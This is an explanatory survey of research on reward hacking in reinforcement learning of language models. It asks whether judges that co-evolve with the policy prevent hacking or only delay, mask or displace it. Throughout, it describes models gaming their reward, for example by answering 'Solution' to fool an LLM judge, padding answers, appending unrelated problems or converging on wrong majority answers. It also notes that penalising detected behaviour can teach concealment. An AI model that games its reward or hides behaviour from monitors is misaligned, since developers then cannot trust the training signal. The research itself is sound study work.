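# Do rewards that co-evolve with the policy prevent reward hacking or only disguise it?

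## Fixed rewards, co-evolving rewards and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is nearly always a stand-in for what the designers want, so the model can find bad outputs that score well, a failure known as reward hacking. One proposed remedy is to keep retraining whatever computes the score while the model trains, so that a loophole closes soon after the model finds it. Researchers disagree about whether this stops the hacking or only makes it harder to see.

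A hack can be very crude. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run meant to train a language model to answer reasoning questions. A second language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received each question with a reference answer and the trained model's response, and returned YES (reward 1) or NO (reward 0). During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The trained model wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", without answering the question, and still received rewards. When Zhao and colleagues later tested the grading model on questions from many subjects, it accepted the single word "Solution" as a correct answer 69% of the time, even though it was given the reference answer.

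### Policy, judge and true quality

The *policy*, written π, is the model being trained. It assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The *judge* is whatever computes the reward. It may be a reward model (a network fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses), a prompted language model as in the run above, or the policy itself. Its score is the proxy reward, R. The designers want true quality, U, which experimenters can only approximate, for example with known answers or human ratings. *Reward hacking* means raising R in ways that leave U unchanged or lower it.

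*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates a formal version that Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the average proxy reward of a policy and $J_U(\pi)$ its average true quality. The pair (R, U) is hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two, π and π′, with

$$J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_U(\pi) > J_U(\pi').$$

Moving from π to π′ raises R but lowers U. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) note in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Skalse and colleagues found that, trivial cases aside, R is unhackable only if it ranks policies in the same order as U. Almost any usable reward is therefore hackable in theory, and the practical question is whether training ever moves the policy from π to π′.

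### Why a frozen reward goes wrong

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes the two stages of standard training on human feedback. Developers first fit a reward model to human preferences, then train the policy to maximise that model's score. The reward model does not change during the second stage, so its score is a *frozen reward*.

A judge's scores are trustworthy, at best, on outputs like those in its training data. Each policy update shifts probability towards responses that score high, including ones the judge overrates. The judge is most likely to overrate responses unlike its training examples, because training never corrected its errors there. The updates therefore move the policy away from the judge's training data, which is called *distribution shift*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example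 of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the judge will learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps.

*CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) documents the shift in a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. Over 1,000 updates against a frozen judge, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a measure of motion in the videos fell from 68 to 28 and image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. Halfway through, the judge scored generated videos above real ones (0.753 against 0.554). This run included a second training term that kept the generator near real footage. In another run without that term, the videos began to blur around update 15 and had collapsed by update 100.

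Distribution shift is the usual explanation for reward hacking, but a judge can also wrongly accept some of the policy's outputs from the start. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment in which wrong answers already made up 56% of what an imperfect checker accepted before reinforcement learning began. Training raised the acceptance rate from 69.5% to 99.4% and cut the share of correct answers from 30.5% to 2.2%. The policy could earn more reward by producing more of the wrong answers the checker already accepted, without shifting to new kinds of output.

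### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the effect systematically. Human labels cost too much for the purpose, so they let a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters play the part of U. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, from which they trained smaller proxy judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both scores. For distance travelled they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, a quantity that is zero when two policies assign the same probabilities and grows as they part. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

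$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where α and β are constants fitted to each set-up. The gold score climbs, peaks and falls, while the proxy score goes on climbing. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and the gold score is back where it began at $\log d = \alpha/\beta$. The best policy therefore comes at about 37% of the distance at which all the gain is gone. Larger judges had a smaller β and so a later peak. A policy of 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one of 1.2 billion.

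Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the pattern with openly available models. The decline disappeared from their runs when they trained five judges, froze them, and used the lowest of the five scores with a light KL penalty. The *KL penalty* subtracts from the reward a multiple of the policy's divergence from a reference policy, usually the starting one. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty alone worked like stopping early and did not change the relation between divergence and gold score. Some recent recipes, including *AgentMath* (2025), drop the penalty to let the policy explore.

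A developer could also buy more preference data before training starts, but the gains grow slowly. Aouad and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where M is the number of comparisons behind the judge and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence. Their experiments, with proxy judges of up to 4 billion parameters, followed the same pattern. The useful K thus grows only with the logarithm of M, so doubling it requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. However, the proof assumes that the developer picks the pairs to compare in advance, with no information about which responses are good. That assumption no longer holds if the developer collects comparisons during training, using responses the policy has recently begun to produce.

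### The co-evolving loop

A *co-evolving reward* is one whose judge changes during training in response to the policy. A reward that changes on a timetable does not qualify. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), for instance, describes a video-editing agent that earned reward for good intermediate steps and drifted into gathering evidence without delivering a result: 44.1% of its attempts ran out of room, against 0.3% when only the result counted. Fading out the reward for steps mitigated the hack, but the fading followed a schedule, whatever the agent did. In a co-evolving loop the policy's own outputs drive the change, and two steps alternate:

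1. With the judge held fixed, update the policy π_t so that it scores higher on R_t. This gives π_{t+1}.
2. Refit the judge in the light of what π_{t+1} produces. This gives R_{t+1}.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already included a variant that kept collecting human judgements on fresh samples and periodically retrained the reward model, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) made this retraining part of its main algorithm.

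That second work also introduced the method that many language-model experiments now use for the policy's step, *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, the judge scores them, and each response i receives an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

its score relative to its siblings. The update makes responses with a positive advantage likelier and the others less likely. Only differences within the group count.

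Gao and colleagues also estimated what refitting the judge should buy. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k equal stages, with a newly trained judge at each stage, and suppose that α and β stay the same throughout and that distances add up. The gold score becomes

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k),$$

a gain of $\beta d \log k$ over a single frozen judge. Much of the later dispute is already in this formula. For any fixed number of refits the peak is still there, only k times further out, so refitting has bought a delay. But if refits keep coming at a steady rate, so that k grows in proportion to d, the logarithms cancel and the peak disappears. Gao and colleagues caution that the law must break down once the stages become short enough. Their calculation also gives every new judge fresh human labels, which many co-evolving rewards do without.

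### Three families of judge

In *self-judging*, the policy's own confidence, votes or verdicts serve as its reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods it studies into two groups. Certainty rewards are high when the policy gives its own words high probability. Agreement rewards depend on how well the policy's answers to the same question match, for example by giving 1 to each answer that matches the majority. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) instead prompts the model to grade its own responses, an approach that He and colleagues leave out of their analysis. The judge in self-judging needs no separate refitting, because it changes whenever the policy does. However, nothing in the loop opposes the policy. A majority vote, for example, rewards agreement whether the majority is right or wrong.

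A *discriminator* is a judge that learns to tell the policy's outputs from reference outputs. The design comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another tries to tell them from real data. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, use it to make small models imitate GPT-5-Chat. Their discriminator D starts as a copy of the policy with an added layer that outputs a score, and its updates reduce the loss

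$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_{\text{teacher}}) - D(y_{\text{policy}})\big),$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reducing the loss means widening the gap between the teacher's score and the policy's. The policy's updates push its own score up and narrow the gap again, so the two are opponents. The teacher's responses give this loop something self-judging lacks, an *anchor*: evidence about quality that enters the judge's updates and comes from neither the policy nor the judge. It is evidence of a limited kind, since resembling the teacher is worth only as much as the teacher's answers are.

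An *adversarial critic* earns its reward by finding faults. In *RLAC* (2025), the policy writes, for example, a short biography, and the critic, itself a language model, names one claim in it that is probably false. An external validator then checks the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim fails, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed, so the two are strict opponents. An output is correct only if it meets every requirement, so a good critic can pick out the one it meets worst and make checking the rest unnecessary. The critic is trained to find real faults in the policy's current outputs. The validator is the anchor, because without it the critic could earn reward by inventing faults.

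### Coevolutionary algorithms

Computer scientists studied such loops long before language models. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each with a fitness function, and breeds the next generation from the best, with random changes. In a *coevolutionary algorithm*, an individual's fitness depends on its interactions with other evolving individuals (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*). The founding example is W. D. Hillis's 1990 work on sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put numbers in order (Casas, 2015, *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*). Hillis evolved the networks alongside the lists they had to sort. A network gained fitness for each list it sorted, and a list gained fitness for each network that failed to sort it, much as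 an adversarial critic is rewarded for each real fault it finds. Self-judging is closer to cooperative coevolutionary algorithms, in which several populations share the credit for a joint result.

The comparison is useful mainly because it shows how such systems have failed. In *cycling*, a side returns to earlier strategies because each one beats only the current opponent. *Loss of gradient* occurs when one side becomes so strong that all the other side's attempts score alike, so the weaker side learns nothing from them. A *collusive equilibrium* is a stable state in which both sides score well without doing the intended task.

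### Three views of the remedy

Most controlled experiments on co-evolving rewards use models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and researchers interpret the same results differently. Ye and colleagues hold that updating the judge prevents hacking, because a judge that keeps learning from the policy's latest outputs never becomes outdated. Their own discriminator runs stayed stable for thousands of steps. Others expect updating only to delay or hide the failure. He and colleagues saw performance rise and then fall under every self-judging reward they trained with, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that policy and judge may settle into a "newly obfuscated equilibrium" of hacking. Su and colleagues, who refit their judge on the generator's current videos and on human preferences between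 real ones, hold that the outcome depends on anchoring the judge to outside evidence of quality, because a judge that follows the policy without such evidence can go wrong along with it.

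## The view that updating the reward prevents hacking

Ye and colleagues are confident in an updated judge because of how they think hacks arise. Distribution shift moves the policy toward outputs that the judge scores wrongly, and a judge that never changes will keep making those mistakes throughout training. If the judge is regularly refitted on the policy's current outputs, a hack should not keep earning high reward for long. The policy must use a trick often to earn much reward from it, so the trick will be common in the judge's next batch of training data, and those examples can correct the judge's error.

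In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) also attribute hacking to distribution shift under a fixed judge. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) call hacking "a fundamental problem with static reward models" that better training settings will not fix. In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare the policy to a player who keeps improving and the frozen judge to a referee who does not. A judge that can rank weak answers may not be able to rank strong ones, so freezing it limits how good the policy can become.

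### Sorting networks and their parasites

The idea goes back at least to Hillis (1990), *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*. Hillis wanted a network that could sort any 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. Human designers had reduced the count from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969. Hillis started with 65,536 networks of 60 to 120 comparisons and arranged them on a grid so that each bred with others nearby. Every network began with the same 32 comparisons, which most of the best human designs share, and the remaining comparisons were random.

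In the first runs, a network's score was the share of a random sample of lists that it sorted correctly, and the better half of the population produced the next generation. Progress soon stopped. One design, or a few equally good ones, took over the grid, and further progress would have required changes that made the networks worse at first. The tests had also become too easy to show which networks were better, since nearly every surviving network passed most of them after a few generations. The best network from these runs needed 65 comparisons, which did not improve on the 1962 result.

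Hillis then let the tests evolve as well. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 lists, scored against the network at the same grid position. Once a flawed design became common, lists that exposed its flaw scored well in many places and spread. Runs with a fixed scoring rule tended to stall after a few hundred generations, but runs with parasites showed no such tendency even after tens of thousands. The best network now needed 61 comparisons, one more than the human record.

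This is good evidence that changing tests can keep a search moving, but weaker evidence about reward hacking. The networks in the first runs had stopped improving, but they had not found a way to score well without sorting. Evolving the tests also changed only which lists the networks had to sort. The check for whether a list was sorted was always correct, so parasites were rewarded only for real failures. A learned reward model, by contrast, can be wrong about what it is supposed to measure.

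### Reward learning without fresh comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested the argument on a learned reward. Their system ran three processes side by side. An agent played an Atari game or controlled a simulated robot, and learned to maximise a predicted reward. People watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip. The reward predictor refitted itself to all the choices so far. If $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ are the predicted rewards of two clips, each added up over the length of the clip, the predictor puts the chance that a person prefers the first at

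$$\hat P = \frac{e^{\hat r_1}}{e^{\hat r_1} + e^{\hat r_2}} = \sigma(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2).$$

Refitting adjusts the predictor so that these chances match the choices people made. Ye and colleagues use the same formula for their discriminator loss, with the teacher's response always in place of the preferred clip.

To test whether gathering comparisons throughout training mattered, Christiano and colleagues ran a version that gathered them all at the start. For this test, a program with access to every clip's true score replaced the human raters. With minor exceptions, both versions received 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game.

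The version without fresh comparisons did poorly and sometimes behaved very oddly. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same moves in extremely long rallies. Christiano and colleagues explain that the predictor had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, and the agent then maximised that part. The program made no mistakes in its labels, so careless labelling cannot be the cause. The two versions differed in when the comparisons arrived, and so in which behaviour they covered.

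Christiano and colleagues asked for many fresh comparisons at the start, then halved the rate each time the length of training doubled. The predictor needed many comparisons to start well, and then enough new clips to keep up as the agent reached unfamiliar situations.

### Three frozen judges and their updated counterparts

In 2025, three groups compared training a language model policy against a frozen judge with training it against an updated one. They used different update rules, and their results differ in the support they give the argument.

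The discriminator comes closest to the mechanism that the argument describes. After each GRPO update of the student, the discriminator is updated on pairs that match each of the student's eight responses to a prompt with the teacher's response, and the student's response is always labeled as the worse one. Whatever the student has just learned to write therefore enters the discriminator's training data immediately as a negative example.

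For the frozen version, Ye and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data. They then trained the discriminator on the fixed student's outputs for two passes, froze it, and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, although the teacher's answers on the main test set average 329. This probably happened because the discriminator had been trained on only one early version of the student. Students fine-tuned this way write answers about as long as the teacher's, so the discriminator had little chance to learn to penalize extreme length. A discriminator that is still being updated can easily tell a 1,300-token answer from the teacher's and will soon score it lower. Ye and colleagues saw no sign of hacking in the run with the updated discriminator.

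Even with the updated discriminator, the 14-billion-parameter student's answers grew to an average of 439 tokens on the same test set, about a third longer than the teacher's answers and its own before training. The extra length may well be useful, since human raters mostly preferred the trained students to the originals. But constant updating did not remove the difference in length, which is about the easiest difference for a discriminator to detect.

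Hong and colleagues worked on mathematics, with policies of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Their judge, which has 1.5 billion parameters, receives the question, the correct answer and the policy's response, and gives a score between 0 and 1. In the updated version, the judge learns from a new pair of responses for each question:

1. A rule-based checker, Math-Verify, looks for responses from the policy that reach the correct answer, and the method picks one of them at random as the good example.
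2. An assistant model rewrites that response so that it ends in a wrong answer. The checker confirms that the answer is wrong, and the result becomes the bad example.
3. The judge's update widens the gap between the two scores, with the same form of loss as the discriminator's.

With the frozen judge, the larger policy's accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1. Accuracy ended at 29.7%, far below the model's 54.6% before this training. With the updated judge, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%.

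Hong and colleagues also tested the judge on VerifyBench, a fixed collection of responses with known verdicts. The judge scored 89.4% before reinforcement learning began and stayed around 89.7% throughout the run in which it was updated. The updates barely changed its accuracy on ordinary responses, yet the updated run succeeded while the other collapsed. The difference presumably lay in responses outside this collection, which fits the argument that hacks are found there.

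The judge's training fits this view less well. Its bad examples came from the assistant model, so it never trained on the policy's own hacks as bad examples. If the policy had answered a question only with hacks, the checker would have found no good example, and Hong and colleagues skip the judge's update in that case. The updates therefore cannot have worked by training the judge to penalize each exploit as it appeared. They may instead have kept its scores tied to whether the final answer was right, which would protect it against many exploits at once.

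A frozen reward does not always fail. Hong and colleagues also trained the same policy with only Math-Verify, a checker with fixed rules, as the reward. Accuracy rose steadily to 57.55%, half a percentage point below the result with the updated judge. Math-Verify left the policy little to exploit because it is strict. In one test it recognised only 345 of 549 correct responses, but just 15 of the 360 responses it accepted were wrong. The failure was therefore specific to a frozen *learned* judge. Updating was also not the only difference between that judge and the updated one, which was anchored to the checker's verdicts during training.

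The last of the three comparisons has no such anchor. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward a model for its own confidence, using a method they call Intuitor. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Let $p_i$ be these probabilities at position i of a response o with n tokens, and let U be the distribution that gives every token the same probability. The reward is

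$$u(o) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_i).$$

The score is zero if the model gives every possible next token equal probability, and grows as the probability concentrates on fewer tokens. It replaces $r_i$ in the GRPO advantage. Normally the current policy computes the score, but in the frozen version the original model computes it throughout.

With 224 responses per update, training with the frozen reward failed at around update 100. Responses suddenly became much longer, and accuracy on held-out problems collapsed. The policy had learned to add a second problem and its solution after finishing its answer. The score is an average over tokens, so a long stretch of confident text can raise it even if the text is irrelevant. Training stayed stable when the current policy computed the reward.

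The reason updating helped here is not obvious. Nothing in the loop marks an appended problem as bad, and a policy that has become more confident about such text should, if anything, reward it more. Zhao, Kang and colleagues attribute the stability to the judge changing along with the policy, but they do not explain how this removes the incentive to append problems.

Their other experiments suggest that updating was not enough by itself. They tried several further measures of confidence, all of which the current policy computed:

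- **Low entropy**, which is high when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, drove a model with 1.5 billion parameters to print the same character whatever the prompt.
- **Total log-probability** made responses shrink rapidly, because each extra token can only lower the total.
- **Average log-probability** had the opposite effect, and the policy quickly learned to gain reward by writing at greater length.

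Even the original reward failed when Zhao, Kang and colleagues first applied it to larger models. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model already tended to solve the problem it was given and then start on an unrelated one. Training with the updated reward made this habit worse, and the model's behaviour collapsed almost at once. The habit closely resembles the trick from the frozen run. Using a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more responses per problem stopped the habit.

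### Judges that improve with the policy

Work by Lu and colleagues gives the point about skill some separate support. They trained a single model with 7 billion parameters to both produce responses and score them, using three kinds of data. The first is questions with several responses whose order of preference is known. The model scores these responses, and its reward is Kendall's τ, which measures how well its ranking matches the known one, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The second is open-ended instructions, for which the model scores its own responses and those scores become the rewards. The third is problems with checkable answers.

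The trained model became a slightly better judge than a separate reward model that Lu and colleagues trained for comparison, scoring 85.15 against 83.55 on RewardBench, a test for reward models. It also did better on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, than a policy trained with the separate, frozen judge (16.46 against 12.08). The judge can evidently improve while the policy does. However, these scores do not measure how much either system hacked its reward, and some of the gain may come from training one model on all the data. Lu and colleagues also include the ranked responses partly to keep the model from hacking its own scores, so they do not rely on co-evolution alone.

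Huang and colleagues update their judge without any new labels. At each step, the judge receives the policy's hidden states, the internal activations the policy computes while processing a response. The method takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses from each group and trains a small part of the judge to widen the gap between their scores. In tests on dialogue, this raised the policy's win rate by 5.2% to 8.0% over the same training with a frozen judge. The original argument for updating the reward requires both fresh outputs and a way to recognise which of them are bad. This method uses fresh outputs, but it relies on the judge's own scores to tell good from bad, so if the top response in a group is a hack, the update will tend to raise its score further.

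### Run length, checkpoints and model size

The frozen judges in the three 2025 comparisons failed after roughly 100, 120 and 300 steps, when their updated counterparts were still working. This shows that a frozen learned judge fails sooner, but not that an updated one never fails, because the updated judges might have failed if training had continued.

The updated discriminator lasted the longest. Its full run took about 2,400 steps, but the first of its three passes through the data was a warm-up in which the student imitated the teacher's answers. The adversarial phase therefore took about 1,600 steps, roughly five times as long as the frozen discriminator lasted.

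The main Intuitor runs were much shorter, with 58 updates for the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and 117 for the larger ones. These step counts understate the runs' length, because a normal update for the smaller models used 896 responses, while one in the frozen comparison used only 224. In one longer test, a model with 3 billion parameters trained for two passes through the problems and stayed close to its peak accuracy. He et al. ran rewards of this kind for even longer and saw performance decline.

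To choose which version of each model to report, Ye and colleagues also saved the student every 50 steps and, among the versions whose answers were of acceptable length, picked the one scored highest by GPT-4o, a language model that served as grader. This is a sensible way to get a good model, but it filters out runaway length, which was the symptom of hacking in the frozen run. The selected model is therefore weak evidence about whether the symptom ever appeared, and the evidence for stability has to come from the curve of the whole run.

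The policies in these comparisons are small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and those of Hong and colleagues have at most 1.5 billion. A stronger policy might find exploits that these models could not, and a stronger judge might catch more exploits. It is an open question which effect would be larger in much bigger systems. Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference, but they tested this only against frozen judges.

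The frozen judges were also fairly weak baselines, since each was a single model. In the runs of Coste and colleagues, an ensemble of five frozen judges, combined with a light KL penalty, had removed the decline. None of the three groups compared its updated judge with such an ensemble. Updating is clearly better than relying on one frozen judge, but it may not be better than the strongest defence that doesn't involve updating.

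### Repeated rounds against a gold reward model

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how much overoptimisation remains when the judge does get fresh and reliable labels. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold reward model. It had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the proxy judges had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model chose the better response in each pair, and a new judge learned from these choices. The policy then trained against the new judge for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

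The first round is ordinary training against a frozen judge, and it failed in the usual way. The gold score dropped below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the base model kept a positive gold score even at such high KL divergence. The gap between the proxy and gold scores also narrowed from round to round.

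The best results came from judges trained on the preferences from every round so far. By the fourth round these judges had four times as much data as the first one, which would probably help even if the data were not fresh. The cleanest evidence that a judge gains from training on the policy's recent outputs comes from another version, which used only the latest round's preferences. Its judge had no more data than the judge of round one, and its policy restarted from the same base model. The difference was that a trained policy, rather than the base model, had written the responses. The collapse disappeared here too, although Wolf and colleagues had only four seeds for this version.

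The gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four in every version. Gao and colleagues' formula would suggest roughly this pattern, because the benefit of k judges grows with log k, which rises by 0.69 from the first judge to the second but by only 0.29 from the third to the fourth. The formula assumes a policy that keeps moving away from its starting point, so it does not strictly apply to one that restarts. The average scores also show only part of the problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full spread of proxy and gold scores, the gap between them widened again at high KL divergence in every round.

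They also describe the state in which further refitting would change nothing. A judge with parameters $\phi^*$ is *performatively stable* if

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(\phi^*)}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big],$$

where $D(\phi^*)$ is the distribution of prompts x and responses y that results from training a policy against the judge $\phi^*$, and $\ell$ measures a judge's error. In words, if developers trained a policy against this judge and then refitted the judge on the policy's outputs, they would get the same judge back. Repeated refitting is certain to reach such a judge under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the judge causes only a small change in what the policy writes. Reinforcement learning generally violates that condition, as Wolf and colleagues point out, because a slightly different reward can favour a very different policy. The rounds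 may still settle down, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Restarting the policy mattered a great deal. The most reliable versions began each round from the base model, which removed any bad behaviour the policy had learned and left only the judge to carry over what had been learned in earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous round's policy. These policies overoptimised again in round two and did not recover. Their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, despite a new judge each round. Their outputs had also become less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to reward. Starting each round from a blend of the previous policy's initial and final weights gave steady improvement on average but could not rescue the worst runs.

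None of the three 2025 methods restarts its policy. They update the judge at every step rather than every 6,000 steps, which may stop a hack before it becomes entrenched. If a hack does become entrenched, the results of Wolf and colleagues suggest that a better judge may not be enough to remove it.

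## The view that updating only delays or hides hacking

Sceptics can grant that a regularly updated judge outlasts a frozen one but doubt that the policy has stopped hacking. Wang and colleagues give the most general version of this worry in their April 2026 survey. A judge compresses many aspects of quality into one score, so outputs of very different worth can score the same. Refitting the judge changes which bad outputs score well, but some probably always will, and training keeps steering the policy towards them. They therefore warn that a policy and judge that adapt only to each other may reach a "newly obfuscated equilibrium".

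Wang and colleagues limit their warning to loops that lack both outside preference data and a judge trained to seek out the policy's exploits, and they still recommend continual updating over fixed judges. They cite mixed evidence for their claim that policies and judges often converge on shared blind spots. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round. The other work they cite supports a narrower point, that penalising behaviour that a monitor detects can teach a model to conceal it.

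### Delay, masking and displacement

The charge that updating "disguises" hacking covers three separate claims, which need different evidence.

*Delay* is the claim that updating only postpones hacking. If it is right, true quality will still peak and fall under an updated judge, but later than under a frozen one, and better settings will delay the fall without preventing it. No finite run can refute this outright, but the claim matters less in practice the longer quality holds up.

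*Masking* is the claim that the policy is already hacking and the reward no longer shows it. A rising reward with falling quality is not enough to support this claim, since that also happens with frozen judges. A judge that starts accepting bad outputs it used to reject would be better evidence, because the updates would then have hidden the problem.

*Displacement* is the claim that the hack moves to a feature the judge cannot detect. To support it, an experiment must show one fault becoming rarer as the reward penalises it, another becoming more common, and true quality not recovering. Experimenters can easily miss displacement if they measure only the fault they set out to fix.

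### Self-judging in long runs

The best evidence for delay comes from He and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 64 problems per step and eight responses per problem. They compared five self-judging rewards. Two were majority voting and self-certainty (the reward Intuitor uses). The other three resemble measures that Zhao, Kang and colleagues also tried: *token-level entropy* (their low-entropy reward), *trajectory-level entropy* (despite its name, the average log-probability) and *probability* (the product of the tokens' probabilities).

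At first, training with majority-vote rewards matched or beat training with the correct answers on three sets of competition problems. Then test accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. He and colleagues also tracked *reward accuracy*, the share of responses that received the same reward from the vote as they would have from an answer key. In one of these runs, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies.

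Majority voting can give mostly correct rewards early in training and entirely wrong ones later. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and all eight responses are wrong. If three of them give 15 and the other five give five different numbers, the vote wrongly rewards three responses but rightly gives the others nothing, so five of the eight rewards are correct. Once training has brought all eight responses to 15, every reward is wrong and the average reward is at its maximum. GRPO learns from reward differences within the group, and there are now none, so the vote cannot correct the error. Gupta and Joshi describe the favourable early stage in another majority-voting experiment, where only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start but 92% of the rewards were.

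He and colleagues then checked whether better tuning would prevent the fall. They varied four settings one at a time, with these results for majority voting:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Responses per problem | With 32, collapse within 180 steps; with 16, within 220; with 8 or fewer, none in one pass through the data |
| Problems per gradient update | With 1, collapse within 20 steps; with 64, the most stable training |
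| Sampling temperature | Unstable at 0.6 and 0.8; stable for longer at 1.2, but with a lower peak |
| KL penalty | Collapse about 40 steps later, with more erratic training |

Taking a majority vote over more responses identifies the policy's most common answer more reliably, but it does not make that answer more likely to be correct.

In the second row, each gradient update uses a single problem, so the policy makes 64 updates on rewards that an earlier version of itself computed. He and colleagues attribute the early collapse to these stale rewards. If they are right, rewards from a more recent version of the policy would delay collapse, which would support the case for updating. But the policy also made 64 times as many updates per step, so it may have collapsed sooner because it changed more.

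Finally, He and colleagues combined the most stable settings and kept training. The model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They conclude that engineering choices affect when these rewards fail but not whether they fail. This is what the delay claim predicts, at least for rewards that come entirely from the policy.

The problem also seems unlikely to be confined to very small models. In further majority-voting runs, the 1.7-billion-parameter model stayed stable longer than a 4-billion-parameter model of the same family, and a 3-billion-parameter model stayed stable about 40 steps longer than an 8-billion-parameter model of its family. Earlier training also mattered. A base Llama model with 8 billion parameters failed by step 40, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout its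 run.

The other rewards failed in much the same way as their counterparts in the Intuitor experiments. The probability reward made answers very short, and both entropy rewards led to repetition. Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass.

These failures illustrate how displacement might happen. He et al. suggest that averaging the log-probability over the length of the answer would probably stop the answers from shrinking. But trajectory-level entropy rewards that same average, and it led to repetition. A designer, not an updated judge, would be making this correction, but a judge that learned to penalise short answers could run into the same trouble.

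### How Intuitor's stable curve fits in

In the Intuitor experiments, training with the updated self-certainty reward stayed stable. The simplest way to reconcile this with later collapses is that the Intuitor runs were shorter. At the default setting of 512 responses per step, 1,000 steps produce about half a million responses. The main Intuitor runs with smaller models used about 52,000, and the longest test used about twice as many. One pass through He and colleagues' data takes about 136,000, and self-certainty had not collapsed by then in their runs either. The models and problems differed, so the counts are only roughly comparable, but the two sets of results do not conflict over the period they share.

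*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* describes later runs in which self-certainty training collapsed after about 200 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics.

In that 2026 work, majority voting stayed stable on the same model and problems, but both rewards collapsed when a general 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) proves that self-certainty can first help and then harm. In its constructed example with a three-token vocabulary, the policy's most likely answer changes from wrong to right and back to wrong during training, so a run stopped while the answer was right would look like a success.

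The evidence against self-certainty is weaker than the evidence against majority voting. The 1,000-step run appears to have used majority voting. In the tuning tests, self-certainty was hardly sensitive to the number of problems per update and did not collapse at any number of responses per problem. But it also brought little improvement, and a policy that barely changes has less opportunity to hack its reward. Gupta and Joshi list the difference between the short stable runs and the longer runs that collapsed as unresolved.

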